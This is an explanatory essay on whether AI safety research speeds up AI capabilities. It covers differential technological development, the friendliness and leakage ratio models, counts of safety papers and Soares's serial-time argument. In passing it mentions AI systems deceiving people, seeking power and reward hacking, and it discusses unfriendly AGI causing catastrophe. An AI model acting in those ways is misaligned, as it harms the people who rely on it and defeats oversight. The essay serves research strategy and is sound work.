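# Capability side effects of AI safety research, and whether to slow or redirect AI development

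## Two kinds of research and the side effects between them

Capability research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research aims to make those systems behave as intended and to keep them from causing serious harm. A project can be both kinds. Safety research that also makes AI more capable speeds the arrival of the systems whose dangers the researchers wanted to reduce.

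*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people detect misuse and hidden functions. Alignment research addresses hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, and systemic safety research addresses hazards in the model's surroundings, such as malicious applications. The paper relates these areas to a rough equation, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard, and systemic safety can lower any of them. More capable systems increase risk, because a stronger system is a greater hazard if something goes wrong.

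The worry about side effects centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the intellectual tasks a human can. Building AGI takes one set of discoveries and making it safe takes another, and nothing guarantees that the safety discoveries will come first. If developers can build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe, somebody may well build it anyway, and a bad enough failure would leave no chance to try again. On this view, the outcome depends on which set of discoveries comes first. This view rests on disputed assumptions, chiefly that an unsafe AGI would be catastrophic rather than just harmful, and that researchers could not solve the safety problems on the finished system as they went along. Anyone who rejects those assumptions has much less reason to care about side effects.

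### What counts as a side effect

The capability side effect of a piece of safety research is the capability progress that the research causes. It is the difference between what AI systems can do at a given date and what they could have done by then without the research. If another group would have found the same method a year later, the side effect is a year's head start, plus whatever people build on the method in that year, rather than everything the method contributes from then on. The side effect doesn't depend on the researchers' intentions or on the size of the safety gain, which is a separate quantity and may well be large enough to justify it.

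Researchers also call these side effects "capabilities externalities", after the economists' word for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, advises researchers to watch the externalities of their own work.

Training a language model to follow instructions makes it more obedient, and that one change improves both safety and capability. Before this training, the model merely continues whatever text a user supplies, so it may respond to a request for a summary with a second request. The developer collects people's judgements of the model's answers and trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Afterwards, the model is more likely to comply when an operator tells it to leave certain files alone,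 which is a gain in safety. It is also likely to complete more of the tasks on a long list, which is a gain in capability and probably the one that customers pay for.

Whether the method counts as safety or capability research depends partly on how its effects are classified. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed questionnaire on the balance between safety and capabilities that lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, alongside reasoning and planning. By that standard the method is capability research with a safety benefit, though a researcher who mainly fears disobedient AI would call it safety research with a capability side effect. Under either label, someone still has to estimate how much sooner more capable systems arrive because of it.

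Capabilities research also affects safety. *Safety and General Capabilities* points out that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers. But their stronger reasoning might also make them better at deceiving people. So a rise in some measure of good behaviour is weak evidence that a project has improved safety on balance. The model may simply have become more capable, and riskier in other ways.

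Capability side effects differ from dual use, where one result has both good and bad uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention machine learning for drug discovery, which has also advanced the design of chemical weapons. That harm depends on somebody choosing the bad use, whereas a capability side effect can occur without any misuse. Even if every customer uses the obedient model for good purposes, the method will still have brought AGI closer.

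Capability side effects also differ from information hazards, in which the harm comes from spreading true information. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a hypothetical case in which design plans for dangerous self-replicating machines are already on the internet while a reliable defence is still far off. Keeping the plans secret would have prevented this. Secrecy only partly remedies capability side effects, because a company can still advance capability by using a secret training method in its own next model. A published safety method can be dual-use, both hazardous as information and a source of capability progress, but the two problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

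### Differential technological development

The idea that the order of inventions matters more than their number comes from the same paper by the philosopher Bostrom, who had a wide range of technologies in mind. Under his principle, which he called differential technological development, people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

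He reached it by considering the weakness of bans. He thought a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and where the technology needs no rare materials or large plants. A leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, where a few violators do limited damage. But a single breach of a ban on destructive, self-replicating nanobots could end humanity. So people often cannot determine whether a technology arrives, but they have some power over how fast it arrives and potentially over the order in which technologies arrive. For nanotechnology, that means getting defence systems in place before many independent powers have offensive ones. For biotechnology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while holding back biological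 weapons for as long as possible.

This reasoning does not depend on the total rate of progress. If every line of research ran twice as fast, each technology would arrive sooner but in the same order. Bostrom draws a similar conclusion that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, except where a responsible country makes them and gains a lead over its potential enemies. (They may still be worth having for other reasons, such as protection against natural hazards.) Relative timing also matters for a safety project with a capability side effect, which moves both the date of AGI and the date when people know how to make AGI safe. Whether the project helps depends on how far it moves each date, and a simple model with two thresholds can quantify the comparison.

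The principle doesn't settle which technologies to delay. When Bostrom applied it, he put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. But an early superintelligence, he thought, could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first nanoreplicators and adequate defences against them.

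That argument ranks AI against other technologies. It doesn't settle how AI capability should rank against AI safety, so someone could accept it entirely and still want the safety work finished before superintelligence arrives. But a delay that gives safety researchers more time also prolongs any other dangers that an early AI would have helped with, so the case for delay depends on how large one thinks those dangers are.

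### From "friendly AI" to "alignment" and "safety"

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build AI himself when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) for a non-profit called the Singularity Institute. He used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, even after the systems have advanced far beyond the human level. He argued that growing computing power lowers the intelligence researchers need to create AI but not the intelligence they need to invent a workable theory of friendliness, so waiting favors people who would build AI without such a theory. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careful project would therefore not fall far behind a careless one unless computing power became extremely abundant. He thought bans unworkable and preferred "selective support",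 which means picking the technology one likes and accelerating it.

In late 2002, Yudkowsky reviewed the AI proposals he had made in 1997. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recounts this alongside the story of another aspiring AGI builder, who was horrified to think that he had almost destroyed the world. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from the institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines able to improve themselves would quickly and far surpass human intelligence.

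The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and "friendly AI" went out of use around 2015. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, with turning the philosophers' concerns into technical problems. Its five problems include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. "Alignment" became the usual word for giving an AI the right goals, and "safety" the wider term. The work changed along with the terms. A theory of friendliness for a hypothetical AGI could improve few products, but a better way of supervising today's models can improve a product within the year, so safety research probably came to produce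 side effects more easily.

### How much AI research is safety research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most recent count. It classified 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, as AI safety, up from 0.3% in 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and chose among four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The authors concede that the borders between safety and its neighbouring classes are fuzzy. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, the third big conference, but this should not matter much because its share in earlier years was similar to that of the other two.

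In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted papers at ten conferences to study how safety research treats racial harm, and got nearly the same result for 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse or loss of control. Their first pass kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics, and their second removed papers that treated the concern only as a side note. A second language model, from a different family, agreed with the first pass on 98% of papers and with the side-note judgement on 85%, though chance alone could produce much of the 85%. Both teams also used DeepSeek models on titles and abstracts, so their totals are less independent than they look.

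Other counts are lower. Roytburg and Miller filtered papers from twelve conferences by keyword and then with a language model, which left 2,874 papers on safety alone and another 609 that mixed safety with ethics. They pooled papers from 2020 to 2025 but did not have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, so the years of fastest growth contribute little to their total. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier using a very broad definition of safety and ran it over a huge collection of articles with English titles and abstracts, but its data stop at the end of 2023.

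| Count | Research covered | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR, ICML | 2026 | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2025 | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 of 102,329 (safety only) | 2.8% |
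| ETO | AI articles of all kinds | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different years. For 2023, the LessWrong count and Silva and Oduro both give 1.5%, which is not far from ETO's figure. For current conference research, 6 to 8% is a reasonable working range.

If the average safety paper contributed as much to capability as the average paper of other kinds, stopping all safety research would remove only about 6 to 8% of the capability progress from these conferences. Anyone claiming a larger effect has to argue that safety papers contribute more than other papers, or that a few of them contribute a great deal. The mix of topics is relevant to that argument. Alignment training, which includes the obedient model, makes up about a fifth of the safety papers in the LessWrong count and 18% in Silva and Oduro's. Interpretability,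 the study of what goes on inside a model, is the largest category in both.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Conference counts leave out both the capability work that companies keep private and the blog posts, preprints and reports in which a large part of safety research appears, so the true share of effort could be above or below the range. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead, and estimates the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures cover only the dedicated field, and most safety papers seem to come from outside it. Among the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the LessWrong team could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list, though the team calls this a lower bound.

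## The friendliness ratio and the leakage ratio

Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, built two small models to quantify capability side effects. They assume that some amount of research remains before anyone can build an AGI of any kind, and that much more remains before anyone can build a safe one, which they call a friendly AI. The first model gives a threshold for judging a single project. The second describes an organisation trying to finish the safety research before the rest of the world finishes the AGI research. Gooen and Shovelain did not estimate the real quantities, so the numbers in their examples only illustrate the method.

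### A pass mark for one project

Write F for the friendly-AI research that people still have to do before they can build a friendly AI, and G for the AGI research that they still have to do before they can build an unfriendly one. The friendliness ratio is

f = F / G

A project's own friendliness ratio is the amount of friendly-AI research it produces divided by the amount of AGI research. The project passes if this ratio is greater than f. Gooen and Shovelain also use the inverse, the leakage ratio, which is the amount of AGI research a project releases per unit of friendly-AI research. A project passes if its leakage ratio is below 1/f.

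A project that produces Fp units of friendly-AI research and Gp units of AGI research leaves F − Fp and G − Gp units still to do. The new ratio, (F − Fp)/(G − Gp), is smaller than the old one exactly when Fp/Gp is greater than F/G, which is why F/G is the pass mark. A passing project therefore leaves less friendly-AI research to do for each remaining unit of AGI research than there was before. This matters because Gooen and Shovelain assume that the result will be an unfriendly AI if people complete the AGI research first, and a friendly one if they complete the friendly-AI research first.

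In the paper's example, F = 2000 and G = 200, so f is 10 and the highest permissible leakage ratio is 0.1. An organisation is choosing among a rat simulation, a mathematical paper and some technical advocacy for friendly AI. The ratios in the table come from the published example, and the other figures assume that each project releases 10 units of AGI research.

| Project | Friendliness ratio | Leakage ratio | Friendly-AI research produced | World's f afterwards |
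|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | 60 | 10.21 |
| Mathematical paper | 11 | 0.09 | 110 | 9.95 |
| Technical advocacy | 14 | 0.07 | 140 | 9.79 |

The rat simulation produces 60 units of safety research but uses up 10 units of G. At a ratio of ten to one, it would have needed to produce 100 units to balance them, so it fails, and later projects have to make up the missing 40.

When f is high, a publication must contain far more friendly-AI research than AGI research to avoid making matters worse. In another of their examples, F is 2000 and G is 20, so f is 100. A publication with 20 units of friendly-AI research and one unit of AGI research then makes matters worse, although most people would probably call it a safety paper.

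### An organisation racing outside research

A project can pass while the world is still heading towards an unfriendly AI, because other people are also doing AGI research. To account for this, Gooen and Shovelain imagine a venture whose job is to ensure that somebody creates a friendly AI. Each year the venture produces Fi units of friendly-AI research and Gi units of AGI research, and everyone else produces Fe and Ge. Gi includes only research that reaches whoever eventually builds AGI, so it excludes results that the venture shares only among trusted groups.

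At constant rates, the world completes the friendly-AI research after F/(Fi + Fe) years and the AGI research after G/(Gi + Ge) years. The venture needs the friendly-AI research to come first:

F / (Fi + Fe) < G / (Gi + Ge)

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators and dividing by G gives

f·(Gi + Ge) < Fi + Fe

and therefore

Fi > f·Gi + (f·Ge − Fe)

The bracket is how far outside safety research falls short each year of the amount needed to balance outside AGI research. The venture has to make up that shortfall before it can leak any AGI research, and then has to produce another f units of safety research for every unit of AGI research it releases.

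Gooen and Shovelain assume f = 10 and Ge = 10, and ignore outside safety research as too small to matter. A venture that leaks nothing then needs 100 units of friendly-AI research a year, ten times the world's AGI output. With a leakage ratio of 0.05, it needs twice as much. They call these numbers "a bit depressing".

Outside safety research helps a little. If Fe is 5 and F and G stay at 2000 and 200, the condition becomes Fi > 10·Gi + 95. The table gives the limits for ventures of different sizes. A venture exactly at its limit would finish the safety research just as the world finishes the AGI research, so it has to do slightly better than the limit.

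| Venture's friendly-AI research per year | AGI research it may leak per year | Leakage ratio | Years until both kinds are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 115 | under 2 | under 0.017 | 16.7 |
| 195 | under 10 | under 0.051 | 10 |
| 400 | under 30.5 | under 0.076 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | under 90.5 | under 0.091 | 2.0 |

However large the venture grows, its permitted leakage ratio stays below the 0.1 that applies to a single project. The difference pays for the imbalance outside. (If outsiders did more than ten units of safety research for each unit of AGI research, the bracket would be negative and the venture could leak more than 0.1. Nobody in this debate thinks the world looks like that.)

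The table also shows why slow safety work tightens the limit. Outsiders complete 10 units of AGI research every year whatever the venture does, so a venture that takes ten years can leak at most 100 of the 200 units. One that takes fifteen years can leak at most 50, and one that takes twenty can leak none. The amount of safety research the venture must supply hardly changes, since outsiders contribute only 5 units a year towards the 2000. A slower venture must therefore leak less AGI research for each unit of safety research it completes.

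Single projects are affected in the same way. If nobody founds a venture and the outside rates continue, f rises from 10 to 11 in just under two years, and the mathematical paper then no longer passes. The advocacy continues to pass for about six years.

A venture as fast as 400 units a year can release three times as much AGI research as everyone else combined and still finish first. But releasing that much would also bring AGI forward from twenty years away to less than five. Anyone who doubts the estimate of F, or who thinks society needs those fifteen years for other preparations, has good reason to prefer a smaller leak than the formula allows.

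### Counting years instead

A natural alternative test compares how much sooner a project brings each kind of research to completion. This test can contradict the ratio test. Gooen and Shovelain do not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from the quantities they use.

Suppose the world produces 5 units of friendly-AI research and 10 units of AGI research a year, with F and G as before. A project yields 3 units of friendly-AI research and 1 unit of AGI research. Its ratio is 3, below 10, so it fails. But the world would have taken 0.6 years to produce the 3 units of friendly-AI research and 0.1 years to produce the 1 unit of AGI research. The project therefore brings safety forward by 0.6 years and AGI by 0.1 years, which shortens the dangerous interval between them by half a year.

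By this second standard, a project passes if its ratio is higher than the ratio at which the world already produces the two kinds of research, here 5/10 or 0.5. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's paper proposed the same condition for people who don't know the value of f. The commenter argued that if the world produces 2 units of friendly-AI research for every 3 of AGI research, a project that yields 3 units of friendly-AI research and 4 of AGI research is beneficial, because it changes the outcome if friendly AI turns out to be slightly more than two thirds as hard as AGI.

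The two tests agree about any project that changes which kind of research finishes first. They disagree only when one kind would finish long before the other. In the example, the safety research would take 400 years and the AGI research 20, so no small project would change the order. Choosing between the tests requires thinking about how the example might be wrong.

The rates may be right but the estimates of the remaining work, F and G, wrong. A small project can then tip the outcome only if F/G is very close to 0.5, in which case a ratio of 3 is excellent. Alternatively, F and G may be right but the rates may change. A small project can then tip the outcome only if safety research speeds up to about ten times the rate of AGI research. It would then take 10 units of safety research to offset each unit of AGI research, so a project that produces only 3 would do harm. The ratio test therefore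 suits people who trust their estimate of the remaining work, while the test by years suits people who trust their estimate of the rates. Rates are easier to observe, which favours the test by years, although today's rates may not last.

The two tests allow very different amounts of capability research. If each conference paper counted as one unit of either safety or capability research, the 6 to 8% share of safety papers would mean less than 0.1 units of safety research per unit of capability research. A project could then release ten units of capability research for every unit of safety research and still pass the test based on years. Under the ratio test with f = 10, it could release only a tenth of a unit.

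That calculation is too generous if most capability papers do little to bring AGI closer. The field had perhaps a thousand AI workers for every alignment worker, but *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, a post from 2023, guesses that only about ten people, in effect, were doing the kind of robustness research that matters for superintelligence. If only one capability paper in a hundred advanced AGI and every safety paper counted in full, the world's ratio would be between 6 and 9, and the test by years would be nearly as strict as the ratio test. But most safety papers probably also contribute little to a friendly AI, which pushes the ratio back down.

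### Fixed thresholds and comparable units

Both models treat F and G as single numbers, but nobody knows either value. *State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020) develops a later version of the idea that allows for this uncertainty. It represents the world as a point on a plane, with distance from an unfriendly AI on one axis and distance from a friendly AI on the other. The outcome depends on which distance reaches zero first. The paper then replaces the point with a probability distribution. Two researchers may agree on how much a funding programme would change the world's path but disagree on whether that is enough, because they disagree about where the world is now. The diagram helps them find that disagreement but doesn't provide the numbers needed to settle it.

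The ratio f may not even be greater than 1. The commenter who proposed beating the world average also imagined that friendly AI might be easy to build after one key insight, while AGI without that insight would need a great many unconnected tricks. Anyone who had the insight would see that alignment was necessary and not hard, and would build the friendly version. In that case F is smaller than G, and a project could release more AGI research than it produces safety research and still pass. Gooen and Shovelain allow that F may be surprisingly low or G surprisingly high, but they offer no evidence for either.

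A harder problem is that the amount of research remaining may depend on the route researchers take. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes research as the technology tree of a strategy game, in which each discovery unlocks others. Some branches lead to a beneficial superintelligence and some to a dangerous one, and different players pursue profit, pure knowledge, or whichever superintelligence is nearest. A discovery may be a crucial step on one branch and useless on another. Whether a project helps therefore depends on what other people go on to do, and nobody can give it a ratio without predicting that. The subtraction in Gooen and Shovelain's model, by contrast, requires 10 units of research to be worth 10 units whatever else people already know.

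The post still recommends predicting a few steps ahead by listing the part of the tree that a project would affect and writing short accounts of its intended and unintended uses. That seems a sensible substitute for a ratio when the research is far from any finished system, but it gives no common scale for comparing two projects.

Gooen and Shovelain leave their units undefined and say only that the units for the two kinds of research are directly comparable. The pass mark doesn't actually need that much. The condition Fp/Gp > F/G is the same as

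Fp / F > Gp / G

so a project passes if it completes a larger share of the remaining safety research than of the remaining AGI research. The rat simulation completes 3% of the safety research and 5% of the AGI research, and fails. Measuring safety research in units twice as large would halve both f and the project's ratio, and the verdict would stay the same.

The model still assumes that units of research add up within each kind, and one critic denied that they do. The critic said the model resembles a video game in which players collect research points, whereas real progress depends on particular insights. The critic also asked how anyone would measure F and G, and suspected that the mathematics was only decorative. Another commenter compared the complaint to old arguments about the Drake equation, which multiplies several poorly known factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations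 the galaxy contains. Few people had thought about some of those factors before the equation listed them. This is a fair defence of the model as a list of things to find out, but it does not help an organisation that must decide soon whether to publish a paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09.

*my simple model for alignment vs capability* proposes counting the "paths" that a research agenda opens. An agenda opens a path when it yields a result good enough to get a name and other people then build on the result or apply it to a real system. The post illustrates this with an invented behaviour called schlokking. A paper that exploits schlokking to shorten training counts as a path to capability, and so does a paper that finds a deliberate and faster way to get the same behaviour. The agenda's ratio is the number of paths to alignment divided by the number of paths to capability. Counting paths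 should be more reliable than guessing at abstract units, but it is only possible after other researchers have reacted, when it is too late to withhold the work. The count also gives trivial and major paths equal weight, and it doesn't measure F or G.

People can also misjudge what belongs on the safety side of the ratio. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, another post from 2023, restates the project ratio as a comparison between how much a technique improves the chance of success and how much it shortens the time to AGI. The post treats RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capability technique, but argues that RLHF's ratio is too low because it helps a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need for commercial products and not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. In Gooen and Shovelain's terms, only work that reduces F counts as safety work, so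 a laboratory could make its products behave much better while barely reducing F and still contributing to G.

### Constant and independent rates

Gooen and Shovelain assume that both kinds of research proceed at fairly constant rates, which mostly makes the venture's prospects look better than they are. If outside AGI research starts at 10 units a year and grows by 10% annually, while outside safety research stays at 5, outsiders use up the 200 units in under 12 years instead of 20. A venture that leaks nothing would then need to produce about 170 units of safety research a year instead of 95. Growth in outside safety research would help the venture, but it would have to be very fast to matter because it starts from such a low base.

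Progress may also be uneven. Kristoffersson and Shovelain expect that it could jump when somebody has one of a few key insights and be slow at other times. An average rate then gives little warning, since G could fall by half in a month. Some safety research may also consist of steps that researchers must take one after another, and adding people would not speed up those steps.

Gooen and Shovelain mention a reason for optimism about the amounts. Much AI research has already been done, so the next unit of AGI research may be hard to find, while the first units of safety research may be easy to find. An equal amount of safety research would then take less effort. Gooen explained in reply to a commenter that this is why they measured research by its significance rather than by hours spent. Converting a budget or a headcount into Fi therefore requires a further model of how effort turns into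 results.

The second assumption about rates is that the venture's research and everyone else's do not influence each other. This is hard to believe, because research matters mostly through what others do with it. In the example with F = 2000 and G = 200, one leaked unit of AGI research brings AGI forward by 0.1 years. A leaked method that makes all outside AGI researchers 1% faster from then on brings it forward by about 0.2 years, even though it contains no more than one unit of new knowledge. Counting only what a project produces would miss at least half of that effect.

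The influence can also be good. In the same example, a result that draws enough people into the field to speed up outside safety research by 1% would bring safety forward by about four years, though only because the example leaves centuries of safety research to do. Advocacy is one of Gooen and Shovelain's three projects, and one can easily credit it with some friendly-AI research under the test for single projects. But advocacy works mostly by changing what outsiders do, which the equations for the venture rule out. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* likewise lists attracting funding and interesting neutral researchers as benefits of prestigious publications.

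Such effects are easy to assign to the wrong variable, as a comment exchange under Gooen and Shovelain's paper shows. One commenter suggested that making AI researchers more sensible about risk would increase G. Another pointed out that G is an amount of research, not a length of time. Researchers who take the danger seriously do less AGI research and more safety research each year, so the change belongs in Ge and Fe. The first commenter agreed. Entering the effect under G would mean judging projects by the wrong f.

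### An outcome that depends only on the order

The model depends most on the assumption that whichever research finishes first decides the outcome. Gooen doubted this assumption, and in the discussion of the paper he called it the most controversial one and "hopefully false". It means that an AGI, once it exists, will quickly bring either disaster or utopia. He conceded that the model is not very useful if people will have a long time to work with an AGI and make it friendly as it develops.

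A commenter replied that an AI could be dangerous without improving itself to world-destroying power within moments, which the commenter considered plainly unrealistic. A team of people might need weeks, months or even years to examine an AI's motivations, and the commenter thought it quite realistic that an AI would become dangerous within that time. This weakens Gooen's concession, because even an AGI that takes years to develop could become dangerous faster than people can find and correct its faults.

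The order would also matter less if some safety research could only begin once an AGI, or something close to it, existed to study. Nobody could then complete all of F before G ran out. On the strict assumption, this makes failure certain, which suggests that the assumption is too strict, not that safety is impossible. If the assumption is relaxed, the length of the interval between AGI and a reliable safety method itself matters. Six months is then much better than ten years, and the test by years, which measures the change in that interval, becomes the more useful of the two.

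Completing the safety research first may also fail to produce a friendly AI. The people who build AGI have to know about the safety method, accept its disadvantages, and tell it apart from methods that only seem to work. Even the lowest leakage ratio doesn't rule out harm. A project could solve most of the alignment problem and release no AGI research, so that its friendliness ratio is unlimited, and still make a disaster more likely if several companies wrongly conclude that the problem is solved and go ahead with building AGI.

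### Friendly AI as an AGI problem

Research that makes an AGI friendly may be largely the same research that makes an AGI, although F and G look like separate stocks in the examples. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 post, reports that people at the Singularity Institute expected something like this. They argued that safety couldn't be added afterwards, so work on friendliness involves fundamental decisions about a system's architecture, which are also decisions about how to build AGI in general. They regarded this as an advantage for their own design, but in Gooen and Shovelain's terms it looks more like a very high leakage ratio.

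Commenting on Gooen and Shovelain's paper, "jessicat" drew a different conclusion from the overlap. Jessicat argued that friendly-AI research should reduce friendly AI to an AGI problem by finding a design that would be friendly once a sufficiently capable AI was put into it. The example was a proposal for automating philosophical reflection, which people might be able to implement with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Jessicat was not sure that the proposal works. If it does, ordinary progress in reinforcement learning also brings the friendly system closer, and the safety research needed to find the reduction is less work than building AGI.

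Other reductions might come from what jessicat called armchair technical philosophy. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were trying to work out how to build a friendly AI with unlimited computing power, hoping to later replace the unlimited power with whatever an AGI can do. Jessicat thought too little work had been done to rule out that, say, twenty highly competent mathematician-philosophers could succeed in twenty years. Jessicat considered Gooen and Shovelain's model mostly accurate only in the most pessimistic case, where the reduction is much harder than AGI itself.

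Gooen replied that the model can accommodate all this. F is whatever research people must do before AGI arrives to make it reliably friendly. If that is only a reduction, and an easy one, then F is small, f is low and there is little need to worry about leaks. F also includes any extra capabilities that the friendly design turns out to need. He thought the size of F was probably a more important question than any the paper addressed, but it required another model.

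The reply's accounting is correct, but the extra capabilities cause a problem, as jessicat's next comment made clear. The work has two stages. In the first, researchers look for the reduction, which takes less work than AGI and leaks little. In the second, they develop the AI capabilities that the friendly design needs, which jessicat expected to go beyond what an unfriendly AI needs. If the friendly design requires 250 units of further AGI research and an unfriendly AI requires 200, then f is 1.25 and the highest permissible leakage ratio is 0.8. But all the work in this stage is AGI research, so if the researchers publish it, the leakage ratio is 1. They will be able to build an unfriendly AI before they can build a friendly one.

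Jessicat saw no way around this except secrecy and restraint. AGI researchers would have to develop the capabilities without publishing them, and refrain from running an unfriendly AI in the period before a friendly one was possible. This plan depends on how people behave during that period. The assumption that the order of completion decides the outcome ignores that behavior, so the objection challenges this assumption as well as the size of F. If the friendly design needs stronger capabilities, the AGI research will always be complete first, and a good outcome is possible only if the order does not decide it.

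Gooen accepted that some private AGI research would probably be necessary but had little faith that it would stay private. He wrote that the tools for building an AGI would be the most dangerous secrets of all time, and he doubted that anyone could keep them for more than twenty years. He thought people were more likely to finish the safety research before anyone built AGI than a private institution was to build AGI, hide it, and then finish the safety research in secret. He warned, though, that both outcomes might be very unlikely.

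The two of them were closer on what to do first. Gooen recommended starting with projects that yield a lot of safety research and need little secrecy, and leaving the leaky ones until later. The ratio supports this order. Suppose the two goals share 100 units of research, which count towards both F = 2000 and G = 200. A project that delivers some of this shared research has a ratio of 1 and fails badly when f is 10. Once researchers have done enough of the safety-only work to bring F below G, the same project passes. By then outsiders may have completed the shared research, in which case the safety researchers don't have to do it and aren't responsible for the leak. Waiting is a problem only if later safety research depends on the shared research, which then has to be done early whatever its ratio.

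## Why lost time may not be recoverable

In Gooen and Shovelain's models, a large enough gain in safety research can outweigh any leak of AGI research. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this in 2022. He kept hearing researchers say that their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good because it used up calendar time, which extra researchers cannot replace.

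### Soares's toy model

Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Different people can work on the four chains at once, but adding people to a chain doesn't shorten it, because each step builds on the one before. Serial time is the calendar time such a chain needs.

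If AGI is 26 years away, researchers who start now can finish the chains a year before it arrives. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives a year before the chains are finished. Soares calls the loss of those two years a death sentence, whatever else the project achieved.

This project would easily have passed the ratio test. It completes 90% of the safety research and, if AGI research proceeds at a steady rate, only about 8% of the AGI research. But the ratio is measured in person-years, while the finishing date depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The test by years gives the right answer only if it measures how much sooner the project lets people finish the last piece of safety work, and this project doesn't let them finish it any sooner. The divisible work wasn't urgent either,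 since 36 people could have done it in 25 years.

Losing two years matters so much in this example because AGI arrives just after the chains end. If AGI were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, the chains would be too long even without the loss. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the chance that losing two years does harm is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now.

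Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. Losing two years then lowers the chance of finishing the chains in time from 62.5% to 57.5%. That is a serious cost, but the project would still be worthwhile if there were more than an 8% chance that nobody would otherwise finish the divisible work. Soares's verdict therefore depends on confidence that the divisible work will get done anyway. (Real projects complete far less of it than this one, and most bring AGI forward by much less than two years.)

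### From the toy model to real research

Soares says he sees alignment research as more complicated than the toy model, but he does expect serial time to be a key resource. He thinks people need a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation before they can reliably point an AGI at a goal, and that finding the right concepts is slow. He compares this work to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of solitary rethinking. He also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, so a new generation has to learn the technical machinery and then find a better way of seeing the problem. If alignment needs three such rounds, a large field can't complete them in five years, and he considers even 25 years optimistic.

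He thinks the clearest example of parallel work is the study of an artificial mind that already exists. Given good tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different part. Most current alignment work falls somewhere between this and purely serial work, and his rule of thumb is that work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how present systems behave.

He then claims that researchers who accept capability side effects mostly get the parallel kind of progress in return, though this is his impression and he gives no count of projects. He is much more positive about theoretical work on the foundations of agency, even though it might also advance capabilities, because he thinks more of its progress is serial. He also thinks its researchers are less likely to publish record-breaking results, and that other AI researchers are less likely to notice an accidental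 leak. But he admits that if unusual research shortens the time to AGI, it could do so by a lot, whereas someone else would probably have had a mainstream idea within months or a few years anyway.

Lost time may be hard to make up later. Soares imagines a conscientious capability researcher who says that the best minds will turn to alignment once a misaligned AI exists to study, and that money will follow them. Soares doubts that much time will remain by then, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries, researchers will publish crucial insights before they learn to keep them secret, security will be poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue. Even if many more researchers do turn to alignment, their researcher-years would not replace the calendar years needed for research in which each step depends on the last.

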